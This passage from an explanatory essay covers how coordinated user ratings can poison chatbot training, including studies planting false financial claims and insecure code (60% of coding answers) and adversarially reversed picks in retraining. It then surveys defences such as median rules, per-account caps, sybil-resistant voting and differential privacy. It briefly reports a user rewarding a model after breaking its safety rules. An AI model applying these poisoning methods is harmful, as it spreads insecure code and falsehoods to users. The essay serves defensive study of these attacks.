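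These false claims rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words. Even in a preliminary run where the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the answers contained them. The multiple-choice results therefore greatly overstate what a person chatting with the model would notice.

The votes had a stronger effect on code. After training, the model included a known security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. It also chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen an existing behavior than introduce a new fact. The same was true in the earlier example of the little-known software library.

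Adding more ordinary feedback hardly weakened the attack. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 others, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, probably because the other examples were about different subjects and so did little to contradict the false claim. This is what the theory of planted signals would suggest.

The team repeated the test on the invented animal with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures were much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers, although the team calls the effects comparable. The training method may therefore matter more than they suggest.

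An attacker would probably have less influence over a commercial rating loop. In a training set as large as Meta's, 100 votes would have made up a hundredth of the share they did in the test with 10,000. Meta also balanced its reward model for hearts with others for helpfulness and safety, whereas Hillel and colleagues trained their model directly on the votes. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

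A company that checked only general ability before a release would have missed the attack, though, because the model's scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

The experiment also stops after one round of training, so it can't show whether the false content would fade or spread once other people rated the new model. Users' objections could correct an obvious error, but a programmer who doesn't notice a security flaw will keep the code, and her reaction will count in the code's favour.

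### Reversing a fifth of the picks

Ferbach and colleagues showed that a generator retrained on users' picks comes to produce what users like most. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, built on this result to study what would happen over many rounds of retraining if a rival company paid people to pick badly.

The effect depends heavily on which picks those people change. In the earlier example, 60% of users pick a warm answer over a plain one. Suppose a saboteur can reverse 20 of every 100 picks. If he chooses them at random, he will reverse about 12 picks of warm answers and 8 of plain ones. That leaves 56 picks for warm answers, so they still take over, but more slowly. If he reverses only picks of warm answers, 40 remain. Plain answers then take over, and after ten rounds they make up 89% of what the chatbot writes.

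Wei and Zhang's theorem expresses this difference as the covariance between how much real users like an output and how much the saboteurs favour it. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The model still moves toward what users like if the covariance is positive, but if it is negative, the guarantee fails, and users' average satisfaction may swing up and down or fall.

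To test this, the researchers used an image generator and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Their simulated users gave airplanes 10 points, cars 9, and so on down to 1 for trucks. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and the researchers retrained it on the 25,000 that the simulated users picked. In the sabotaged runs, the researchers reversed 20% of the comparisons behind those picks.

With honest picks, airplanes became more and more common. With random reversals, the generator still made a fair number of airplanes and cars, although results varied a lot between runs. When an algorithm chose the reversals that would do the most damage, the generator ended up making mostly pictures from the three least popular classes.

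A single round of sabotage did only modest harm. An even mix of the ten classes would average 5.5 points. After one round, the average was 6.4 with honest picks and between 5.5 and 5.6 under the five targeted methods the researchers tried, so the sabotage cancelled nearly all of the improvement but left the pictures about as popular as an even mix. Repeating the sabotage, with new reversals chosen for each new version of the model, caused the larger decline. The pictures stayed about as sharp as before, so a company that checked only their quality would not have noticed.

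Companies can't rely on reference data to undo such an attack. When Wei and Zhang added real pictures to each training set, the mix of classes moved back toward that of the real pictures, but not toward what users preferred. The same happens in the warmth example. If half of each training set consists of reference answers, evenly split between warm and plain, the share of plain answers settles at 55% with the saboteur's targeted reversals, compared with 45% without them.

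This setup is further from a commercial chatbot than Hillel and colleagues' is. The generator makes small pictures, and all the simulated users share one fixed taste. The saboteur has learned that taste from his own customers and knows how many of his reversals will succeed, which a real saboteur might not know. Wei and Zhang's theory also assumes that each round of training finds the best possible model.

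The saboteur also needs to reverse a fifth of the comparisons, a far larger share than Hillel's attacker needed to promote one false claim. He is trying to overturn a preference that affects every comparison, so every honest choice counts against him.

### What private logs hide

Researchers don't seem to have documented a case in which chatbot users coordinated their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, let alone measured the effect on the next model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies don't publish their rating logs. A company might notice if 500 accounts gave a thumbs-down to the same kind of answer in the same week, but nobody outside the company could.

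Hearing of no attempt to steer a chatbot this way is stronger evidence against a campaign as public as #Keep4o than against a few dozen people in a private chat, because the organisers of an open campaign have to recruit in public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a small, secret group has tried it, and that outsiders would have had a 10% chance of finding out. Hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to 47%. If she starts with the same estimate for an open campaign, which outsiders would have had a 90% chance of noticing, hearing nothing should lower it to 9%.

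Without the logs, researchers have to look for feedback elsewhere. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, and infers what users thought of an answer from what they wrote next. A user who rephrases her question, for example, was probably dissatisfied. The researchers call this feedback noisy as a training signal. In one conversation, the user responded favourably after getting the model to break its safety rules, so a company that trained on such reactions would encourage harmful answers.

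Public conversations like these can show what people complain about, but not how they use a thumbs button or whether they coordinate their ratings. Without releasing any conversations, a company could publish the share of its ratings that comes from the most active 1% of raters, and how often groups of accounts suddenly start to rate the same kind of answer in the same way. It could also report how the reward model's scores change when engineers leave those accounts out.

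## Aggregation and collection rules that resist strategic ratings

A company can rarely tell from one rating whether the user meant it, but it can choose how to combine ratings and whose ratings to include. Some ways of combining them leave users with no reason to misreport. Rules about whose ratings to include limit how far a committed group can move the model, even if its members are sincere.

### The middle report

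Suppose the company in the warmth example uses the median of the five reports instead of the mean. The users want 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, so if they all report sincerely, the median is 2. If a user who wants 9 reports 10 instead, the median is still 2. The users who want 2 already have what they want.

A user whose ideal is above the median can change the result only by reporting a number below the median, which moves the result further from her ideal. The reverse is true for a user whose ideal is below the median. The median is therefore strategyproof as long as users' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each user has one ideal and likes a result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction.

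The median ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. The result would still be 2 if the other two users wanted 3 instead of 9. Whether this is unfair depends on how much worse a large miss is than a small one. The users' distances from their ideals add up to 14 at a warmth of 2 and 16.8 at the mean of 4.8, so the median does better by that measure. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the total is 98 at the median and 58.8 at the mean, so the mean does much better.

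A company can protect the minority without giving up sincere reports. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) builds on a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. The theorem covers rules for a single scale that treat all users alike and never choose a result outside the range of their reports. With n users, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of their reports and n − 1 numbers fixed in advance. If the company adds 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the five reports, the median is 4. By Renault and Trannoy's formula, averaging gives the same result when everyone exaggerates, but with the median rule the company also learns what users want.

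### Why more options make it harder

The median resists strategic ratings because single-peaked preferences rule out most rankings. For example, nobody who wants a warmth of 9 prefers 2 to 5. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that must handle every possible ranking. If such a rule involves no randomness and can produce at least three results, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets her favourite.

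A chatbot's answers vary in length, caution and many other ways besides warmth. A company could take a separate median for each, but this removes the motive to misreport only if what users want on one scale doesn't depend on the result on another. Someone who likes warmth in short answers but finds it tiresome in long ones might get a result they prefer by misreporting.

### One annotator against ten

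When people compare answers instead of reporting a number for warmth, a company would have to infer their tastes from their choices. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study k annotators who each compare n pairs of answers chosen in advance. An answer's value to an annotator is a weighted sum of its d measurable features, and her weights can be positive or negative. The company wants the chatbot whose answers have the highest average value across annotators.

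The annotators choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. When one answer is one point warmer than the other, an annotator with a weight of 0.4 on warmth picks it 60% of the time, and one with a weight of 4.6 picks it 99% of the time. An annotator can therefore exaggerate her preference by choosing more consistently than she sincerely would.

A rater can also invent a dislike. Suppose Ann cares only about warmth and Bea only about detail. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of warmth and no detail. A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the company should choose A. If Ann pretends that detail bothers her as much as warmth pleases her, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the company chooses B, which she prefers.

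Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, even under a published method designed for annotators who disagree. In a version of their example, ten annotators each put a weight of 1 on accuracy. An eleventh cares only about cheerfulness, and nobody cares about emoji. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and zero for everything else. Answer B scores zero for accuracy, 0.01 for cheerfulness and 1 for emoji. If the eleventh annotator pretends to put a weight of 10 on emoji, B appears to be worth 10 in total and A 9.9, so the company chooses B even though it is worth nothing to the other ten.

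This example depends on the company letting one person claim as much weight as the other ten combined. With a limit of 2 on each weight, B would have lost easily. But a company that doesn't know how strongly people feel can't set such a limit without also reducing the weight of some people who really do feel strongly.

### The price of a guarantee

A strategyproof method can do just as badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof turns an election into a training problem in which each candidate is an answer with its own feature. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

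Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing that shared answer gives a total value of 9.9, but a rule that follows one annotator picks her favourite, for a total of 1. Drawing the annotator at random doesn't help, because the second choice is nobody's favourite. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can also decide by a vote between two answers fixed in advance, but when there are many possible answers, those two will rarely include the one everyone likes.

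This is a worst case. Annotators who mostly agree would lose much less.

### The pessimistic median

To avoid this cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the company can set each average feature of the chatbot's answers independently within some range. Making answers warmer must not force the company to make them longer, for example. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then has five steps:

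1. For each annotator, find the weights that make her choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Around this estimate, mark out the set of weights that are reasonably consistent with her choices.
3. Take the median weight on each feature across annotators, and repeat this for every combination of weights from their sets.
4. Score each possible chatbot by the lowest value it would have under any of these medians.
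5. Choose the chatbot with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, guards against choosing a chatbot that looks good only because the company has little data about it.

The median works here because of the independence assumption. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the best chatbot is as warm as possible, and if it is negative, as cool as possible. An annotator who likes warmth can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like warmth even more. If the company knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by misreporting.

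In practice the company has to estimate the weights, and an error can change the sign of a median, so a small motive to misreport remains. With high probability, annotator i can gain at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as many comparisons per annotator halve this limit, apart from changes in κᵢ. The number κᵢ is large if her comparisons cover the possible chatbots poorly. If every pair she saw was equally warm, for instance, her choices contain no information about how she feels about warmth. Similar guarantees usually require good data only about the best chatbot. This one requires it for every chatbot the company might choose, because a false report could lead to any of them.

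If annotators are sincere, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of two terms. With k annotators each making n comparisons, the first term is proportional to 1/√k and the second to k/√n, so adding annotators shrinks the first but increases the second. To keep the second term from growing, a company that doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. Paid annotators could supply them, but ordinary users could not, because at the rate of hearts in Meta's data, a user would have to send about 100,000 messages to leave a hundred hearts.

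The first term also depends on a condition missing from the proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median weight approaches the mean as the number of annotators grows. This is true if tastes are spread evenly around the mean, but not in general. Suppose 60% of annotators put a weight of −1 on warmth and 40% put a weight of 4. The mean is 1, so a warm chatbot has the higher average value, but the median is −1 however many annotators there are. The method therefore selects a cool chatbot, and the minority's stronger preference has no effect, just as with the simple median.

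### Copying a random annotator

Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them, may already resist some misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws an annotator at random and copies her choice between two answers. Her choice matters only when the lottery draws her, so she does best to pick the answer she prefers.

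The result is exact only if annotators always pick the answer they prefer. If an annotator's sincere choices vary, so that she picks the warmer answer 60% of the time, she can gain by picking it every time. The theorem also assumes that the training questions have the same mix as those the chatbot will face, and that the chatbot chooses between two answers with the probabilities it learned.

Because of that last assumption, the result doesn't contradict the earlier Borda count example, in which an annotator helps answer A by marking C as better than B. There, the company chooses one winner from three answers, so a false comparison between B and C can affect whether A wins. Training that pushes a chatbot toward its highest-scoring answers is closer to the Borda example.

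The lottery also treats weak and strong preferences alike. Suppose 90 of 100 users slightly enjoy dark jokes and gain 1 each from them, while the other ten hate them and lose 20 each. The jokes do more harm than good, but the lottery includes them 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from such a lottery has no upper limit in the worst case. In their tests on four datasets of real human choices, including 2,387 people's ratings of chatbot answers, the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare, but some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

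### Who gets counted

The median can't protect the company from people who submit many ratings. In the earlier example, a collective with 2% of users supplies 50.5% of the ratings. If its members give a 10 and everyone else gives a 5, the mean rating is about 7.5, but the median is 10. The median would be 5 if the collective supplied less than half the ratings.

The simplest remedy is to cap what each account can contribute. Suppose there are 10,000 users, 200 of them in the collective, and each user receives 100 answers. Members rate half of their answers. Other users rate each answer with 1% probability, so about 63% of those users rate at least one. If the company averages each account's ratings and counts each account once, the collective's share of the total weight falls to about 3%.

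A company could instead invite a random sample of users to give one report each. How well this works depends on who replies. If every member of the collective replies but only a tenth of other users do, the collective submits 17% of the reports. If fewer than about 2% of other users reply, most of the reports come from the collective.

| Whose reports count | Collective's share | Mean warmth | Median warmth |
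|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 50.5% | 7.5 | 10 |
| One vote per account | 3.1% | 5.16 | 5 |
| Random sample, everyone replies | 2.0% | 5.10 | 5 |
| Random sample, all members and a tenth of others reply | 16.9% | 5.85 | 5 |
| One vote per account, 32 accounts per member | 50.7% | 7.5 | 10 |
| Random sample, everyone replies, 32 accounts per member | 39.5% | 7.0 | 5 |

The last two rows show what happens when members open fake accounts. A cap leaves out people who never rate, so 32 accounts per member are enough for a majority. A random sample can include those people, which raises the number to 50 if everyone replies. Both methods also discard information. A user who rated fifty different answers told the company more than someone who rated one, and a sample of a thousand users may include nobody with a particular rare disease.

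### What fake accounts do to a median

One person with fake accounts can control a small vote. In the five-user example, someone who wants 9 can open two more accounts and report 9 from each. The reports are then 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 2 to 9.

Todo and colleagues prove that only one kind of rule treats accounts alike, keeps the result within the range of the reports, and lets nobody gain from extra accounts or false reports. The company fixes a default value in advance. If some reports are below the default and others above it, the result is the default. If all the reports are on one side, the result is the report closest to the default. With a default warmth of 5, a single user who wants less than 5 can stop millions of others from raising it. A large chatbot will almost always have users on both sides, so in practice the result would stay at the default regardless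 of the ratings.

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise for elections with fake voters (sybils) and many people who don't vote. The organiser adds a fixed proportion of virtual votes for the status quo. Suppose 100 accounts report the warmth they want, and 55 of them belong to a collective that wants 10 while the rest want the current 5. The median is 10. If the company adds 20 virtual reports of 5, only 55 of the 120 reports are for 10, so the median is 5 and the warmth doesn't change.

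With those virtual reports, more than 60 of the 100 accounts must want a warmer model before the warmth can rise, so a sincere majority of 55 would fail too. Meir and colleagues call the two goals safety (fake voters can't push the result away from the status quo against the wishes of genuine voters) and liveness (genuine voters can still change it). They show that no other rule achieves a better trade-off when any of the genuine voters may abstain. If everyone votes, genuine voters can still bring about change when up to a third of the electorate is fake, according to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017).

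The virtual votes work somewhat like reference data in training, since both tie the model to something the company chose. Smaller updates, by contrast, only slow down a persistent collective.

Meir and colleagues get a much better trade-off if the active voters are chosen at random and each of the others delegates her vote to the active voter closest to her in opinion. A chatbot company could let people who don't want to rate answers delegate to the rater closest to them, though they would have to make the effort to describe what they like.

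### Checking identities and track records

Identity checks deal with fake accounts more directly. Todo and colleagues note that many websites ask only for a valid email address, so extra accounts cost almost nothing, and that authentication and a participation fee might discourage them. A paid subscription already works as such a fee. At $20 a month, 31 extra accounts for each of the 200 members would cost the collective $124,000 a month. But counting only paying users would leave out everyone on the free version. Authentication also raises a privacy problem, because people may not want their names attached to conversations about their health or their employer.

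The company could cap each account's influence without keeping names with the ratings. It could apply the cap and then remove the IDs, but it must combine the ratings before deleting the information that links them.

A company can also give more weight to people who have been reliable in the past. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan's system does this by trying to identify the most accurate annotator over time. This makes sense for questions with a right answer, such as whether a program runs. Warmth has no right answer, and a company that measured reliability by agreement with the majority would give less weight to the two sincere users who want 9.

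Track records make new fake accounts less useful, but a collective can still build a good record by rating sincerely on topics it doesn't care about, then use that record on the topic it does care about. For the random lottery, by contrast, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that sincerity is an annotator's best policy even if she doesn't know her chance of being drawn, but only if that chance doesn't depend on what she reports.

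Payments can also encourage honest ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes, such as output agreement and the Bayesian truth serum, that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the answer. These might suit annotators, who already work for money. But if a scheme pays people for agreeing, members of a collective could earn the payments by coordinating on false ratings.

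### Adding noise to training

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits both what a model can reveal about any one record in its data and how much that record can affect the model. In the usual version, the training algorithm scales down any example's contribution to a weight update that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. The strength of the protection depends on a number called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any given outcome of training by at most about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance for failure.

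The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Ten records together have a budget of 10, which raises the factor to about 22,000. If each rating counts as a separate record, someone who submits fifty ratings has fifty times the budget of someone who submits one. To limit each user properly, a company would have to treat all of that user's ratings as a single record.

In *Crowding Out The Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues tested how well this resists collectives that plant a signal. They used four datasets (two of images, one of résumés and one of bank marketing records) and budgets from 1 to 15. In all four, the smaller the budget, the larger the collective had to be before the model reliably learned its signal. The noise also made the model less accurate, and they conclude that a company can't rule out significant influence this way without making its model uncompetitive.

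Solanki and colleagues did not test ratings, but the effect on a reward model would probably be similar. The collective that plants a recommendation for a little-known software library relies on a few hundred ratings out of a million, so noise added for privacy could hide its signal. It could also hide a few hundred sincere complaints about answers on a rare disease. The researchers warn that a company might use privacy as a pretext for weakening groups that object to its model, though they found no specific evidence of this. They also suggest that privacy could help a collective recruit, because people may be more willing to join if they think nobody can identify them.

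### Secrecy and disclosure

A company could also keep its methods secret. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". If so, annotators who don't know the rule might rate sincerely. But secrecy makes a collective more likely to overshoot its goal, because its members don't know what share of the ratings they contribute.

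But a user doesn't need to know much to exaggerate. Someone who wants 9 and finds the model too cold will report 10 under almost any averaging rule. Organised groups can learn the rest by experiment, as the Chinese fan clubs did, while an ordinary user lacks the time and accounts to do so. Secrecy may therefore favour organised groups.

Keeping the rule secret also wastes the main benefit of a strategyproof rule. The median removes the reason to exaggerate, but users who don't know that a company has switched to it from the mean will go on exaggerating. If everyone wants 5 but reports 3.5 because the current model is too warm, the median is 3.5, just like the mean.

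Some evidence suggests that information can improve feedback in other ways. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends that researchers tell annotators about a system's known limitations, or show them its current behaviour between rounds of training, partly so that they can see how their choices affect it. In the paper's study, showing people a single video beforehand significantly changed their preferences. A company could abuse this by showing people only the behaviour it wanted them to approve of. Seeing how ratings change the model might also encourage users with a cause to rate strategically, so disclosure is safest when the rule gives them nothing to gain by doing so.

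A company could publish how it combines ratings and how much weight one account can have, but keep secret the signs it uses to detect fake accounts. Users don't need to know those signs to rate sincerely, and people who run fake accounts would use them to avoid detection.

### When the minority has a point

Many of these defences also make it harder for a small group with a real grievance to change the model. Suppose a chatbot is rude to the 2% of its users who write in a particular dialect. Under a median, their reports have no effect on the result. Virtual votes for the status quo make change even harder, weighting by agreement with the majority reduces the group's influence, and the noise from differential privacy may hide their complaints. If they organised to press thumbs-down on every rude answer, a company could mistake them for a hostile collective.

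A cap on each account is easier to defend. It reduces the influence of people who rate a lot, whatever their opinions, and leaves each member of the minority with as much influence as anyone else. A random sample has the same advantage if people reply at similar rates, and the company can invite more people from small groups. Someone then has to decide which groups deserve extra invitations, and a determined collective will argue that it is one of them.

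Another way to protect minorities is to set a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the model with the highest average welfare among those that leave nobody below the floor. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In their data on chatbot answers, the floor removed the worst outcomes, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

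They do not claim that this rule is strategyproof, and it seems to invite exaggeration, since a user can gain extra weight by overstating how much an answer harms her. A company that wanted both protection and honest reports would need some evidence of harm besides the ratings, which is easy to get for some complaints. If ten users report that the chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the company can look up the dose, and it doesn't matter whether the ten coordinated. The speakers of the dialect could likewise send in rude answers, which engineers could test by asking the same questions in standard English, but no such test can settle how warm the chatbot should be.
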